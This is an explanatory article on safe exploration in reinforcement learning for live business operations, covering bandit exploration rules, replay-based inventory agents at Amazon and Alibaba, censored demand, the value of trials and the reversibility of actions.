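# Safe exploration in reinforcement learning for live operations

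## Exploration, exploitation and what changes in a live operation

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to make a series of decisions from the rewards that follow them. The agent starts with no information about what its actions will do, so it repeatedly tries actions and adjusts to the results. Researchers developed most of the methods on games and simulations, where a bad move loses a few points. When the same methods set order quantities in a warehouse, prices in a ride-hailing market or temperatures in a cooling plant, mistakes can lose money, drive away customers or damage equipment. Safe exploration keeps losses or dangerous outcomes within stated limits while the agent is still learning.

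### States, actions and rewards

The standard model of sequential decisions is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of states, actions, rewards and the probabilities of moving from one state to another after each action. For a warehouse that places its orders every Monday, the state is what the planner knows that morning: the stock on the shelves, the deliveries on their way and the time of year. The action is the quantity to order, and the reward is the following week's profit. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the current state and action are all one needs to predict the next state.

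A policy is a rule that gives an action, or probabilities over actions, for each state. "Order up to 40 units whenever fewer than 10 remain" is a policy. The baseline policy is the one that runs the operation now, and anyone who wants to replace it has to show how the new policy compares.

An agent that maximized each week's profit separately would do badly, because today's order affects next week's stock. The usual goal is therefore to maximize the return, a sum in which later rewards count for less: r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. The value function gives the expected return from each state under a particular policy. According to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, a discount factor of 1 − 1/T corresponds to an agent that expects to continue for about T steps. With weekly steps and γ = 0.9, the horizon is about ten weeks, and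 profit half a year away is weighted by 0.9²⁶, or about 6 percent. An agent with that setting gives almost no weight to customers who leave in the autumn because of an order it placed in the spring.

Bandit problems are simpler because actions bring rewards but do not change the state that follows, so the agent only has to find out which action brings the most reward. The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", with different and unknown payouts.

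The usual measure of how well an agent learns is its regret, the reward it lost by not following the best policy throughout. For a bandit problem, the textbook *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) defines regret as R(T) = μ*·T − Σ μ(aₜ), where μ* is the average reward of the best action, T is the number of rounds, and μ(aₜ) is the average reward of the action that the agent took in round t. Nobody in the business knows the best policy yet, and a manager will more naturally compare the agent with the baseline policy. The two comparisons can give different results. An agent that copies a mediocre baseline policy for a year builds up regret every week, but the business does no worse than it would have under the baseline.

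### Three ways to explore

Exploitation means choosing the action that looks best given what the agent knows, while exploration means choosing an action partly to learn what it does. They conflict because the agent sees only the reward of the action it took, so it may learn nothing from the action with the highest immediate reward. The monograph *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) treats the bandit problem as the simplest form of this conflict.

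Suppose the warehouse sells a fresh product and throws out whatever remains on Sunday. Every Monday then starts from the same position, which makes this a bandit problem. The planner can place the usual order or a larger one, and a week is a success if the product neither sells out nor leaves much waste. Across similar products, the usual order has succeeded in 600 of 1,000 trials and the larger order in 2 of 5. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) uses the same counts, plus a third action that has failed too often to matter here.

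A greedy agent, one that only exploits, places the usual order because 0.6 is higher than 0.4. It will keep doing so, since one more result hardly changes an average over 1,000. But the larger order has been tried only five times, so its true success rate could still be 0.3 or 0.7. Russo and colleagues simulated this problem by giving a greedy agent three untried actions with success rates of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and running it 10,000 times for 1,000 periods each. The agent did not always settle on the best action. If the worst action succeeds in its first two trials, its estimate rises above the 0.5 at which the others start, and the agent keeps choosing it instead of trying them.

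The simplest remedy is the ε-greedy rule. With probability 1 − ε the agent takes the action that looks best, and with probability ε it picks at random among all the actions. At ε = 0.05, the larger order gets half of the random picks, or 25 of every 1,000 choices. If its true success rate is 0.4, each of those choices loses 0.2 of a success on average, for a total of 5 successes per 1,000 choices. The loss continues indefinitely because the rule keeps sampling the larger order at the same rate, however strong the evidence against it becomes. ε can be reduced over time, but a fixed schedule still doesn't adjust to the trial results.

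Upper confidence bound methods use a calculation instead of a random pick. For each action, the agent adds a margin for uncertainty to the average reward so far, then chooses the action with the highest total. In UCB1, the textbook version, the margin is √(2 ln t / n), where t is the number of rounds so far and n is the number of times the agent has tried that action. After 1,005 rounds, the margin is 0.12 for the usual order and 1.66 for the larger one. The totals are 0.72 and 2.06, so UCB1 picks the larger order. Its total exceeds 1, the highest possible success rate, because the margin is still large after only five trials. If the larger order kept succeeding at a rate of 0.4, UCB1 would pick it 134 times in a row before returning to the usual order, and would get about 27 fewer successes than if it had picked the usual order each time. After that, it would pick the larger order less and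 less often.

Thompson sampling, first proposed in 1933 for clinical trials, chooses each action with a probability equal to the probability that it is the best one. The agent keeps a probability distribution over each action's success rate. If all success rates are treated as equally likely at the start, this is a beta distribution whose parameters are the number of successes plus one and the number of failures plus one. The parameters are (601, 401) for the usual order and (3, 4) for the larger one. Each week the agent draws a random number from each distribution and takes the action with the higher draw. With these counts, it chooses the larger order about 18 percent of the time. One more failure with the larger order would change its parameters to (3, 5) and lower that chance to about 10 percent, while one more success would change them to (4, 4) and raise it to 29 percent. After 50 trials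 with 20 successes, the chance would be well below 1 percent.

Over a long run, the rules that respond to evidence have better guarantees. According to *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, expected regret grows no faster than T to the power 2/3 when ε shrinks on a suitable schedule, and no faster than the square root of T under UCB1, ignoring logarithmic factors. If an agent runs ten times as long, the limit on its regret rises 4.6-fold with the shrinking ε and 3.2-fold with UCB1. With a fixed ε, the regret itself rises about tenfold. These results describe total regret, but a manager using UCB1 also has to get through the 134 weeks in which it chooses the order it has the least data on.

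### The warehouse

A hypothetical warehouse that reorders 1,000 products every week illustrates what this costs at scale. Under the baseline policy, a product earns $100 a week on average, with a standard deviation of $200, so the warehouse earns $100,000 a week on average.

Now suppose an ε-greedy agent with ε = 0.05 takes over and already matches the baseline policy whenever it exploits. Each week it orders a random quantity of about 50 products. If a random order earns nothing, the warehouse loses $100 of profit on each of those products, which comes to $5,000 a week, or $260,000 a year. Zero profit is a rough assumption, because a random quantity close to the usual one may cost only a few dollars, while a pallet of something that nobody buys costs more than the forgone profit.

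The loss is also hard to detect. If the products vary independently, the weekly total has a standard deviation of 200 × √1,000, or about $6,300, so a shortfall of $5,000 looks like an ordinary poor week. The random orders yield information slowly, because each product receives one only about once in 20 weeks. Estimating the average profit of a single alternative quantity with a standard error of $50 takes 16 trials (200/√16 = 50). At that pace, 16 trials take 320 weeks, more than six years, even if every random order is for that quantity. An agent can do much better by pooling evidence across similar products or choosing its trials more carefully, but it still gets only one result per product per week.

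### Outside the simulator

In a simulator, 320 weeks are no obstacle. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, Rawat (2026) uses the term "simulator omnipotence" for the advantage researchers in the field have traditionally had, since they control the process that generates the data and can easily run another million trials. *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (2020) adds that a simulated agent typically observes the whole system, experiences no delays and faces no consequences for bad choices.

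There is usually only one copy of a live operation. Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester (2019) point out in *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* that real systems have no separate training environment, so all the data come from the system in operation, and the agent must perform reasonably well throughout. Methods that collect data from hundreds or thousands of copies in parallel are therefore usually of no use.

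A live operation also cannot be restarted. Simulated training typically runs in episodes. When one ends, the program restores the starting position and the agent tries again. *Leave no Trace* (2017), a paper on robots that learn to undo their own actions, explains that without automatic resets, a bad policy can easily put the system into a state from which it cannot recover, and learning then stops until a person resets it by hand. A person can reset a robot arm, but nobody can restore a warehouse's stock and its customers' mood to what they were last week.

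Feedback is also slow. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues mention systems in which one decision step lasts from an hour to several months, and rewards that take months to appear, for example in advertising or drug therapy. Russo and colleagues compare a banner advertisement on a website with a highway billboard. The website can show each visitor a different banner and count the clicks, but the billboard changes only once every few months and every driver sees it, so data are scarce and a poor choice is very expensive. Many live operations are more like the billboard than the word "trials" suggests.

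Delay causes a different problem from slowness because it separates an action from its effect. An order that leaves a shelf empty may appear to cost little that week if customers buy something else. Some of them do not return the next month, but by then the agent has placed several other orders and may attribute the lost sales to the wrong one. The agent also cannot observe some parts of the state. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues give the examples of wear on motors, build-up in pipes and a user's state of mind. If a pump loses efficiency through wear that the agent cannot observe, the rules of the environment seem to be changing.

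Finally, errors affect particular people, and a total can hide this. In the warehouse, the $5,000 is a total over 50 products, and an error on one of them may mean that a clinic did not get its supplies. For this reason, Dulac-Arnold and colleagues recommend that evaluators look at the worst-off user as well as average reward, and report the separate parts of the reward instead of one total.

### Three meanings of "safe"

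The three exploration rules account for none of this. They rank actions by expected reward and by how little is known about them, but experienced staff may have avoided an untried action for good reason. *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) describes most exploration methods as "blind to the risk of actions".

The term "safe exploration" is older than that survey. Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues (2008), in *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, used it for the control of industrial plants, with a simplified gas turbine as their test case. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, noted that there were already many articles on the subject and defined it in terms of MDPs. García and Fernández then sorted the literature into methods that change what the agent maximises and methods that change how it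 explores. The term reached a wider audience in AI safety through *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a research agenda that called safe exploration arguably the most studied problem on its list.

These authors use "safe" in different senses. In one sense, an agent is safe if it performs no worse than the baseline policy, within a stated margin. García and Fernández's definition of safe reinforcement learning suggests this sense with the phrase "reasonable system performance". Dulac-Arnold and colleagues also suggest it when they observe that system owners often set a minimum level of performance before they let an agent operate the system. The $5,000 a week concerns safety in this sense. Performance is measured in money or some other reward, and a good month can make up for a bad one.

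"Safe" can also mean that the system stays within its operating limits, such as a maximum temperature, a maximum load or the capacity of a cold store. *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* (Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) uses the word this way when it discusses robots and data-centre cooling units, whose critical constraints the agent must never violate. More profit does not justify overheating a server hall. Researchers usually express such limits as a constrained MDP, which sets ceilings on expected costs alongside the reward. Engineers who let learning agents run real cooling plants had to respect limits of this kind. An agent can only respect limits that someone has written down, and operators often leave out the ones they take for granted.

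The remaining sense of safety is freedom from irreversible harm. Moldovan and Abbeel observed that nearly all mathematical guarantees for exploration assume that the agent can get from any state to any other, and so can eventually recover from any mistake. This assumption fails for a helicopter, which cannot recover from a crash. They therefore required that exploration leave the agent able to return to its starting state with a probability the user chooses.

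An agent can be within its limits when irreversible harm is already unavoidable, as the turbine simulation of Hans and colleagues shows. The agent controls the fuel, and too much fuel makes the combustion chamber hum, which can damage the turbine. A reward below −1 counts as damage. With fuel at 0.9 and humming at 8, the reward is about 0.8, so a check on the current reward would not reveal the danger. But the agent can cut fuel by only 0.05 per step, and the next level of humming is the current level times twice the new fuel level. Even if the agent cuts fuel to 0.85 at once, humming jumps to 13.6 and the reward falls to about −4.3.

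Each of these failures can happen in the warehouse without the others. One ordering policy earns $3,000 a week more than the baseline policy by overfilling the cold store. Another stays within all the building's limits but loses $5,000 a week. A third could match the baseline's earnings for a whole trial without any problem in the cold store, while its stockouts drive a large customer to sign a long contract with a competitor.

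## Deciding whether live exploration is needed

The warehouse can avoid these failures if its past records already contain what the agent would explore to learn. Whether they do depends on how much of the operation the agent's orders affect. *Structure-Informed Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inventory Management* (Maggiar, Eisenach and colleagues, 2025) divides the state into exogenous variables, which evolve independently of the agent's actions, and endogenous variables, which its actions change. Customer demand is usually exogenous, since people want a product whether or not the warehouse has ordered it, while the stock level is endogenous. If the only unknowns are exogenous and the records contain their past values, a planner can replay history under any ordering policy and calculate what that policy would have earned.

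### Replaying history at Amazon

Suppose customers wanted 30, 50 and 20 units of a product in three past weeks, and each Monday's order arrived before that week's sales. A policy of ordering up to 40 units would have sold 30, 40 and 20, and carried 10, 0 and 20 units into the following weeks. Ordering up to 50 would have sold 30, 50 and 20, and carried over 20, 0 and 30. The higher target gains 10 sales but requires storing 20 more units for a week. The planner can calculate this without placing an order, and can test a thousand other policies on the same three weeks. An agent can also explore inside the replay without losing money on bad orders.

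Madeka, Torkkola and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Inventory Management*, trained a buying agent for Amazon this way. For each product, they treat four variables as exogenous: demand, the selling price, the purchase cost and the vendor lead time (the delay between an order and its delivery). The selling price counts as exogenous because a large retailer matches its competitors' prices, so its price changes have nothing to do with the agent.

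Given these histories, the stock level follows by arithmetic. The stock at the end of week t is Iₜ = max(Iₜ₋₁ + Aₜ − Dₜ, 0), where Aₜ is the total of earlier orders that arrive in week t and Dₜ is demand. The formula stops at zero because customers who find the shelf empty mostly buy elsewhere, so unmet demand does not carry over. The week's reward is the price times the units sold, minus the cost of the units ordered. Because both formulas are known exactly, Madeka and colleagues could calculate how a small change in the policy, a neural network, would have changed total profit over the replay. They then repeatedly adjusted the network in the direction that raised profit.

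The method also makes good use of data, because it tests every policy on every product's history. Madeka and colleagues prove a bound on replay's error that shrinks with the square root of the number of products and grows only with the logarithm of the number of policies compared. With 80,000 products and a million candidate policies, there is a 95 percent probability that all the estimates are accurate to within about 1 percent of the widest possible range of total reward. With the 1,000 products of the hypothetical warehouse, the bound is about 9 percent, which could easily exceed the difference between two sensible policies. The bound also assumes that products vary independently and that the records show demand in full.

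Sales records usually understate demand because they miss the customers who would have bought an item while it was out of stock. This missing part is called censored demand. An online retailer can estimate it from visits to the product's web page. Suppose 800 people view the page while the item is in stock and 40 of them buy it, a rate of 5 percent. Another 200 view it after it has sold out. Madeka and colleagues would add 5 percent of 200, or 10 units, and replay the week with a demand of 50. The estimate depends on the assumption that the later visitors would have bought at the same rate, and the method does not work for a warehouse that takes orders by telephone, because it has no page views.

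They trained the agent on 104 weeks of data from 80,000 products and tested it on 19 later weeks. They compared it with an "oracle" that was given all future demand, prices, costs and lead times. When every policy started from the stock that a newsvendor policy would have left, the agent earned 79 percent of the oracle's reward. The newsvendor policy, a classical rule that balances the cost of ordering too much against the cost of ordering too little, earned 65 percent. A modified newsvendor rule that accounts better for lead times earned 74 percent, so a good part of the improvement did not require reinforcement learning.

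In the live trial, Madeka and colleagues randomly assigned 10,000 products to either the agent or the existing production system, which ran a newsvendor policy. Over 26 weeks, the agent held 12 percent less inventory, plus or minus 6, with no statistically distinguishable change in revenue. Random assignment makes this strong evidence that a policy trained on replay can work in a real supply chain. The revenue result is harder to interpret because the paper gives no margin of error for it, so a reader cannot tell how large a loss the trial could have missed. The trial tested a finished policy, after the agent had done its trial and error in the replay.

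### Alibaba's DeepStock

Alibaba applied the same idea on a larger scale. *DeepStock* (Xie, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that by October 2025 was ordering all the products Alibaba itself sells on Tmall, its online marketplace. The agent covered more than 100,000 products in about 20 main warehouses, or over a million separate stock levels.

The replay again needs an estimate of demand on days when an item sold out, which Alibaba extrapolates from the time of the stockout. If an item sells out after 40 units, at an hour when half the day's sales have usually been made, a simple extrapolation gives a demand of 80. The replay also assumes fixed delivery times, although real ones vary. Xie and colleagues found that the simpler model made training easier, which outweighed the loss of realism.

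Xie and colleagues' main contribution is two rules for the form of the policy. The first makes the network output a target for total stock instead of an order quantity. The order is then the target minus the stock on hand and on its way, or zero if that is negative. With a target of 100 units and 70 in the system, the agent orders 30. Inventory planners call this a base-stock policy. A network that outputs order quantities directly has to learn from scratch not to order more when the shelves are full. The second rule builds the target from a few figures for past and forecast demand, weighted by the network, so that stronger demand generally leads to larger orders. In tests on Alibaba's past data, the same learning method without either rule was out of stock on a share of days 10.1 percentage points higher and held its stock 6.1 days longer. The rules steer learning but do not limit what the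 agent can order, because the network could in principle learn to cancel them out.

The evidence from live operation is positive but less conclusive than Amazon's. In July 2024, Alibaba gave the agent control of 10 percent of its imported products. Compared with the other 90 percent, their stockout rate (the share of days that end with an empty shelf) fell by 0.83 percent and their turnover time (the average time a unit stays in stock) fell by 9.53 days. Alibaba had picked these products because they were performing badly and had much room for improvement. Products in a bad spell tend to recover somewhat under any policy, and the comparison with the other 90 percent does not remove this effect.

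In April 2025 the agent took over all the imported products and 87 percent of the domestic ones, which left too few products for a live comparison. Alibaba instead simulated what its previous system would have done that month, using actual delivery times. Turnover time was one day shorter than in the simulation for imported products and two days shorter for domestic ones, with no distinguishable difference in stockouts. These figures are more modest than the pilot's and probably more representative, but they depend on the accuracy of the simulation. Turnover time for imported products in July and August 2025 was also 20 percent lower than a year earlier, though Xie and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison does not control for other changes.

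Alibaba estimates that the agent reduced inventory by 350 million RMB out of an assumed 5 billion, saving about 13.3 million RMB a year in capital costs. Columbia Business School puts the annual saving at over $1.8 million. At the same rates, a retailer with a hundredth of that inventory would save about $18,000 a year, which would not pay for the specialists who maintain such a system.

The Chinese retailer JD.com also had success with a policy trained on historical data. *A Practical End-to-End Inventory Management Model with Deep Learning* reports that holding and stockout costs both fell substantially in a field experiment there. Replay can therefore remove most of the need for exploration at a company that sells many products, records demand well and has no influence over prices.

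### Where replay fails

Replay fails when the new policy would have produced data that the old one did not. Censored demand is the most common case. Suppose the warehouse stocks 40 units of a product and sells all 40. Demand was at least 40, but the sales record is the same whether customers wanted 40 units or 400.

More weeks of the same data may not show whether a different order would earn more. Suppose customers buy a fresh product in cases of 20 units, each unit sold earns $6, and each unit left over on Sunday loses $4. With 40 units in stock every week, the warehouse sells 20 in slow weeks and 40 in busy ones, and half the weeks are busy. In busy weeks, customers may want 40 units or 60. If they want 40, the present order is right, and raising it to 60 would lose $80 a week. If they want 60, the larger order would earn an average of $20 a week more, because the extra units bring in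 $120 in busy weeks and lose $80 in slow ones. Sales records at a stock level of 40 would look identical in both cases, however many weeks they covered. If the warehouse has only sales data, it can find out only by ordering more, and one order of 60 in a busy week is enough.

Some statistical methods avoid the problem by assuming that past stock levels were often higher than the best order quantity. *The Data-Driven Censored Newsvendor Problem* (2024) points out that many businesses have no reason to believe this and may be unable to check it, since checking requires knowing the best order quantity.

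Other information can sometimes replace the larger order. In *On Implications of Demand Censoring in the Newsvendor Problem*, Besbes and Muharremoglu (2013) studied a planner who sees sales and whether any customer left without the product, but not how many did. When demand comes in large units, as with the cases of 20, this yes-or-no record almost removes the need to explore. In the example, one note that a customer asked for a third case would settle the question. Besbes and Muharremoglu suggest that shops post signs inviting customers to ask about missing items, and that staff record when someone accepts a substitute. Such records may cost less than the stock wasted in a trial, so they are worth trying first.

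*Confidence Intervals for Data-Driven Inventory Policies with Demand Censoring* shows that the intuitive approach of first correcting demand data for lost sales and then choosing a policy can give estimates that do not converge on the right answer, however much data one collects. One likely problem is that a correction such as Amazon's fills in an average. If lost sales average ten a week but are zero in some weeks and twenty in others, a replay that adds ten every week understates the variation that safety stock has to cover. The successful trials at Amazon and Alibaba suggest that the errors were tolerable there, but they do not show that a cruder correction would work elsewhere.

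Suppliers create a similar gap. If the warehouse has always ordered 40 units from a vendor who could ship at most 50, a replay of a policy that orders 100 will show all 100 arriving. Madeka and colleagues assumed that vendors fill every order in full, and they warn that this assumption can change which policy looks best. When vendors deliver short, a policy that always buys more may do better in reality than in the replay, because its extra stock covers the weeks with poor deliveries. Large orders may also change the unit cost, and the records contain no lead time for weeks without an order.

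Vendor capacity is also censored. *Deep RL Dual Sourcing Inventory Management with Supply and Capacity Risk Awareness*, by Liu, Liu and Eisenach, explains that a retailer learns a vendor's limit only when the vendor fails to deliver the full order. The paper therefore forecasts how much will arrive given the size of the order, instead of replaying past deliveries. An earlier Amazon paper, *Learning an Inventory Control Policy with General Inventory Arrival Dynamics* (2023), reports that such a model still predicted well when a new policy placed the orders in a large live trial. Forecasting arrivals extends the range of replay, but only to order sizes reasonably close to those that vendors have already received. A small warehouse that plans to become a vendor's largest customer has no comparable orders in its records.

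Prices are the clearest case. Maggiar and colleagues count the price as exogenous only if the agent does not set it. A shop that has always charged $10 has no record of how many people would buy at $12, and a replay that keeps demand the same at the higher price will make every further increase look profitable. Data from a period when prices varied can help if the changes were not a response to demand. A hotel that charges more during festivals has records in which high prices accompany high demand, which could be misread as evidence that raising prices increases demand. An agent that sets fares in a ride-hailing market faces the same problem and will usually need some deliberate price variation.

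Stock levels can also affect demand directly. When one brand of gloves runs out, sales of another brand rise, so demand for the second brand depends on orders for the first. Stockouts may also drive customers away for good. A replay that uses last year's demand would then include customers whom the new policy would have lost.

### The cost of never exploring

A manager who cannot replay a policy can still lose out by keeping the baseline policy, because a baseline that updates itself from its own sales can get worse over time. *Models of the Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management* (Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt, 2006) analyses how this happens to airlines. An airline sells cheap and expensive tickets for the same flight and protects some seats for passengers who will pay the higher fare. It uses past sales of expensive tickets to decide how many seats to protect. But some passengers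 who would pay the high fare buy a cheap ticket if they can get one. If the airline protects fewer seats, more of these passengers buy cheap tickets, high-fare sales fall, and the airline concludes that it should protect fewer still.

An earlier conference paper of the same title, by Kleywegt, Cooper and Homem-de-Mello (2004), gives a numerical example. A flight has 100 seats, with fares of 1 and 0.7. On average, 50 passengers want only the cheap fare, 50 will pay either fare but prefer the cheap one, and 50 want only the expensive one, and they arrive in that order. The best policy protects 95 seats for the expensive fare. The airline wrongly believes that there are only two groups of 75, each tied to one fare, so it would protect 70. That number is too low, but it stays at 70 if the airline never updates its forecast. If the airline starts with all 100 seats protected and updates the number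 from observed sales, the number falls over many flights to zero, the worst possible value. If demand exactly matched the averages, revenue would be 98.5 with 95 seats protected and 70 with none.

The fresh product sold in cases can suffer the same decline. Each unit sold earns $6 and each unit left over loses $4, so the best stock level is the smallest one that covers demand in at least 60 percent of weeks, since 6/(6 + 4) = 0.6. Suppose slow and busy weeks are equally likely, and customers want 20 units in slow weeks and 40 in busy ones. The best order is then 40. A planner who treats sales as demand looks at the last five weeks and orders the smallest quantity that would have covered at least three of them. Half the time, at least three of the five weeks will have been slow, and the order drops to 20. From then on the warehouse sells exactly 20 units every week, so the planner never sees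 a reason to order more, and the warehouse earns $120 a week instead of an average of $140.

Alibaba retrains its agent about every six weeks on the latest 90 days of data, so the agent's own orders shape the records it learns from next. Alibaba's demand estimates for sold-out days help prevent a similar spiral, but if they were consistently too low, each retraining could lower the stock targets a little further.

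The remedy is to overstock on purpose from time to time. Besbes and Muharremoglu worked out how often a planner who sees only sales needs to do so. Their policy orders its current estimate of the best quantity for a number of periods. If the resulting sales show that a larger order might be better, it raises the order for a shorter test. Raising it by half, for example, would take the fresh product from 40 units to 60. If a larger order might still be better after the test, the policy raises the order again. Once sales indicate that the best quantity is below the test level, that quantity becomes the new estimate, and a longer stretch of normal ordering begins.

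The number of test periods this requires grows with the logarithm of the total number of periods. An operation that runs for 10,000 periods needs roughly twice as many tests as one that runs for 100, so the share of time spent on tests shrinks as the operation runs longer. No policy can do fundamentally better with censored sales of this kind. Besbes and Muharremoglu show that deliberate overstocking is not necessary for the best rate of learning if customers buy many small units instead of a few large cases. A planner who should sell out in 40 percent of weeks but sells out in 50 percent can tell from that alone that the order is too small. With large cases, selling out may only mean that demand matched the stock exactly.

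A few tests can improve decisions considerably. Kumar and Mouchtaki (2026), in *What is the Value of Censored Data?*, considered a planner with 50 past sales figures, all from stock levels too low to reveal the highest demand, who analyses them with a standard statistical method for incomplete observations. They measured the extra cost of the planner's next order under the least favourable pattern of demand. Replacing one of the 50 figures with the result of an order large enough to show demand in full reduces that cost by about 23.5 percent, and replacing five reduces it by about 61 percent. Without any large orders, results stop improving after a few dozen observations. These percentages apply to the worst case and exclude the cost of the large orders. Kumar and Mouchtaki also note that changing order quantities can be awkward for suppliers and may require extra shelf space, another reason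 to prefer a few well-chosen tests to constant variation.

### Whether a trial pays for itself

A trial is worth running if the information it provides is worth more than the trial costs. Suppose the warehouse manager is considering a new ordering policy that replay cannot assess. The manager thinks there is a 10 percent chance it would earn $1,000 a week more than the baseline policy, and otherwise it would be no better. A trial that settles the question costs $2,000. If the warehouse can use the answer for 52 weeks, the information is worth 0.1 × $1,000 × 52 = $5,200, and the trial gains $3,200 on average. If the product line closes in 10 weeks, the information is worth only $1,000, and the trial loses $1,000 on average. The trial breaks even on average if the warehouse can use the answer for 20 weeks.

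The sum rests on several assumptions:

- Without the trial, the warehouse would keep the baseline policy.
- The $2,000 covers everything, including profit lost during the trial, and a failed trial leaves no lasting damage to customers or equipment.
- The weeks are those that remain after the trial ends, the gain is the same in each of them, and switching policies is free.
- Money next year is worth as much as money today, which matters little over 52 weeks.
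- The trial always gives the right answer.

The last assumption is the least realistic. If the trial detects a real improvement only 70 percent of the time, its value over 52 weeks falls to $3,640. Suppose also that a new policy that is not an improvement loses $500 a week, and that the trial approves such a policy by mistake 5 percent of the time. The expected loss from these mistakes is 0.9 × 0.05 × $500 × 52 = $1,170, which reduces the trial's value to $2,470. This is still more than the trial costs, but only by $470.

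Even this accuracy may be hard to reach. The warehouse's weekly profit has a standard deviation of about $6,300, so it would take 40 weeks of results to estimate the average with a standard error of $1,000, which is as large as the gain. If the warehouse has only 52 weeks, 12 remain to use the answer, and the information is worth at most $1,200. To settle anything, a $2,000 trial has to test something narrower, such as whether customers would buy a third case.

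The 10 percent is the manager's judgement, and cheaper evidence can change it before anyone places an unusual order. If a partial replay or a month of notes on lost sales lowers the chance to 3 percent, the trial's information is worth $1,560 over 52 weeks, and the manager should not run the trial. If the evidence raises the chance to 30 percent, the information is worth $15,600 over 52 weeks, and the trial would be worth its cost even over 10 weeks.

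## Separating reversible actions from irreversible ones

The calculations for a trial assumed that a failed trial does no lasting damage, which is true of only some actions. The warehouse can order 20 extra units of a fresh product and go back to its usual order the following Monday. But if it cancels a supplier's contract, it may find a week later that the supplier has sold the capacity to someone else.

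### What makes an action reversible

An action that moves the operation from state s to state s′ is reversible if some return policy, a rule for getting back, leads from s′ to s with a high enough probability, soon enough and at an acceptable cost. These limits need numbers so that an action can be tested against them, such as a return within four weeks, for at most $500, with a probability of at least 99 percent. An operation never returns to exactly the same state, if only because the date has changed, so the planner also has to list what the return must restore, such as stock, cash, the condition of a machine or a customer's willingness to buy.

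The cost of undoing an action depends on how the action turns out. Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026), in *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions*, use the example of an online shopping agent. Every step costs 1 unit, except that sending back a shipped item costs 10. The agent can undo adding an item to the cart for 1 unit by removing it. Undoing an order costs 3 units if the item has not shipped, because the agent cancels, searches again and refills the cart. If the item has shipped, the agent has to send it back instead of cancelling, which brings the total to 12.

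The cost is 12 only if all goes well. The item may sell out before the agent gets it back into the cart, which forces another search, and this can happen any number of times. Canonaco and colleagues therefore distinguish the lowest cost of a successful return from the highest possible cost. For the placed order, the lowest cost is 12 and the highest has no limit. They suggest that an agent may need human approval for any action without an acceptable upper limit on this cost.

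Their model contains no probabilities, so it treats a loop that nearly always ends immediately the same as one that might run for years. If refilling the cart succeeded 90 percent of the time, the return from a shipped order would cost 12.2 on average and would exceed 20 about once in 100,000 cases. A manager with good estimates of these probabilities could reasonably let the agent place the order, but without them the stricter test is safer.

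### Why regret guarantees assume a way back

In the bandit problems of the first section, an agent that makes a bad choice loses at most one round's reward. In an MDP, a bad action can also leave the agent in a worse state, where it keeps losing reward until it gets back. The usual guarantees assume that the agent can get from any state to any other, which rules out permanent traps. Theorists call such an MDP communicating, and *The regret lower bound for communicating Markov Decision Processes* (2025) still describes the assumption as "standard".

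Regret bounds account for the speed of recovery through the diameter, which is the average time needed for the slowest journey between any two states under the fastest policy for that journey. *Achieving Tractable Minimax Optimal Regret in Average Reward MDPs* (2024) calls an MDP communicating if its diameter is finite. In the worst case, according to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), regret grows at least as fast as √(S·A·d·m), where S is the number of states, A the number of actions, d the diameter and m the number of steps. If the slowest recovery takes 52 weeks instead of 4, this minimum rises by a factor of √13, or about 3.6. If recovery is impossible, d is infinite and no useful guarantee remains because, as Tewari (2012) explains in *REGAL*, the agent may land in a state from which it cannot reach the best rewards.

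In the simplest example of this failure, an agent must choose between two unmarked doors in the first round, before it has any information. One door leads to a reward of 1 in every later round and the other to a reward of 0, and the agent can never come back out. If it takes the left door with probability p, its expected regret over T rounds is (1 − p)(T − 1) when the left door is the good one and p(T − 1) when the right door is. These add up to T − 1, so the regret is at least (T − 1)/2 in at least one of the two cases. Over 1,001 rounds that is at least 500, and it grows with longer runs. Letting the agent wait outside for a reward of 0.5 per round doesn't help, because it then loses 0.5 per round in both cases compared with choosing the good door.

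*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) calls this the "Heaven or Hell" problem and criticises a common way around it, comparing the agent only with the best it could still do from its current position. By that standard, an agent behind the bad door performs perfectly, because every action there earns the same. A manager whose main customer has left would not accept that comparison, because it ignores the loss. To avoid the bad door reliably, the agent needs to know something about the doors in advance or have somebody to ask.

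### Exploring only where return is likely

Moldovan and Abbeel rely on advance knowledge. Their agent starts with a belief β, a probability distribution over the MDPs it might be in, and updates it after every step. They imagine that someone recalls the agent at a random time T. An exploration policy is δ-safe if there is a single return policy for which

E[probability of reaching s₀ from S_T] ≥ δ,

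where s₀ is the home state, S_T is the state in which the recall finds the agent, and the average runs over the MDPs in the belief and the states that exploration may lead to. With δ = 0.99, the agent expects to get home in 99 percent of recalls. Among the policies that pass, it picks the one with the highest total of expected reward and a bonus for visiting little-known states.

Moldovan and Abbeel show that simpler rules fail by constructing a small MDP as a counterexample to each. A list of permitted actions is not enough, because safety can depend on how often the agent repeats an action. One late delivery rarely loses a customer, but delivering late every week eventually will. A way back in every possible world is also not enough if the agent cannot tell which world it is in. If a technician knows that one of two valves will restore the pressure and the other will flood the room, but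 not which is which, a way back exists but the technician cannot count on finding it.

Planning with average probabilities also fails. Suppose the warehouse's discount has an estimated 50 percent chance of winning back a lapsed customer. If each offer has an independent 50 percent chance, at least one of ten offers will succeed 99.9 percent of the time. But the 50 percent may instead mean that half of lapsed customers have gone for good and the other half will return at the first offer. Ten offers then win a customer back only half the time, no more often than one offer.

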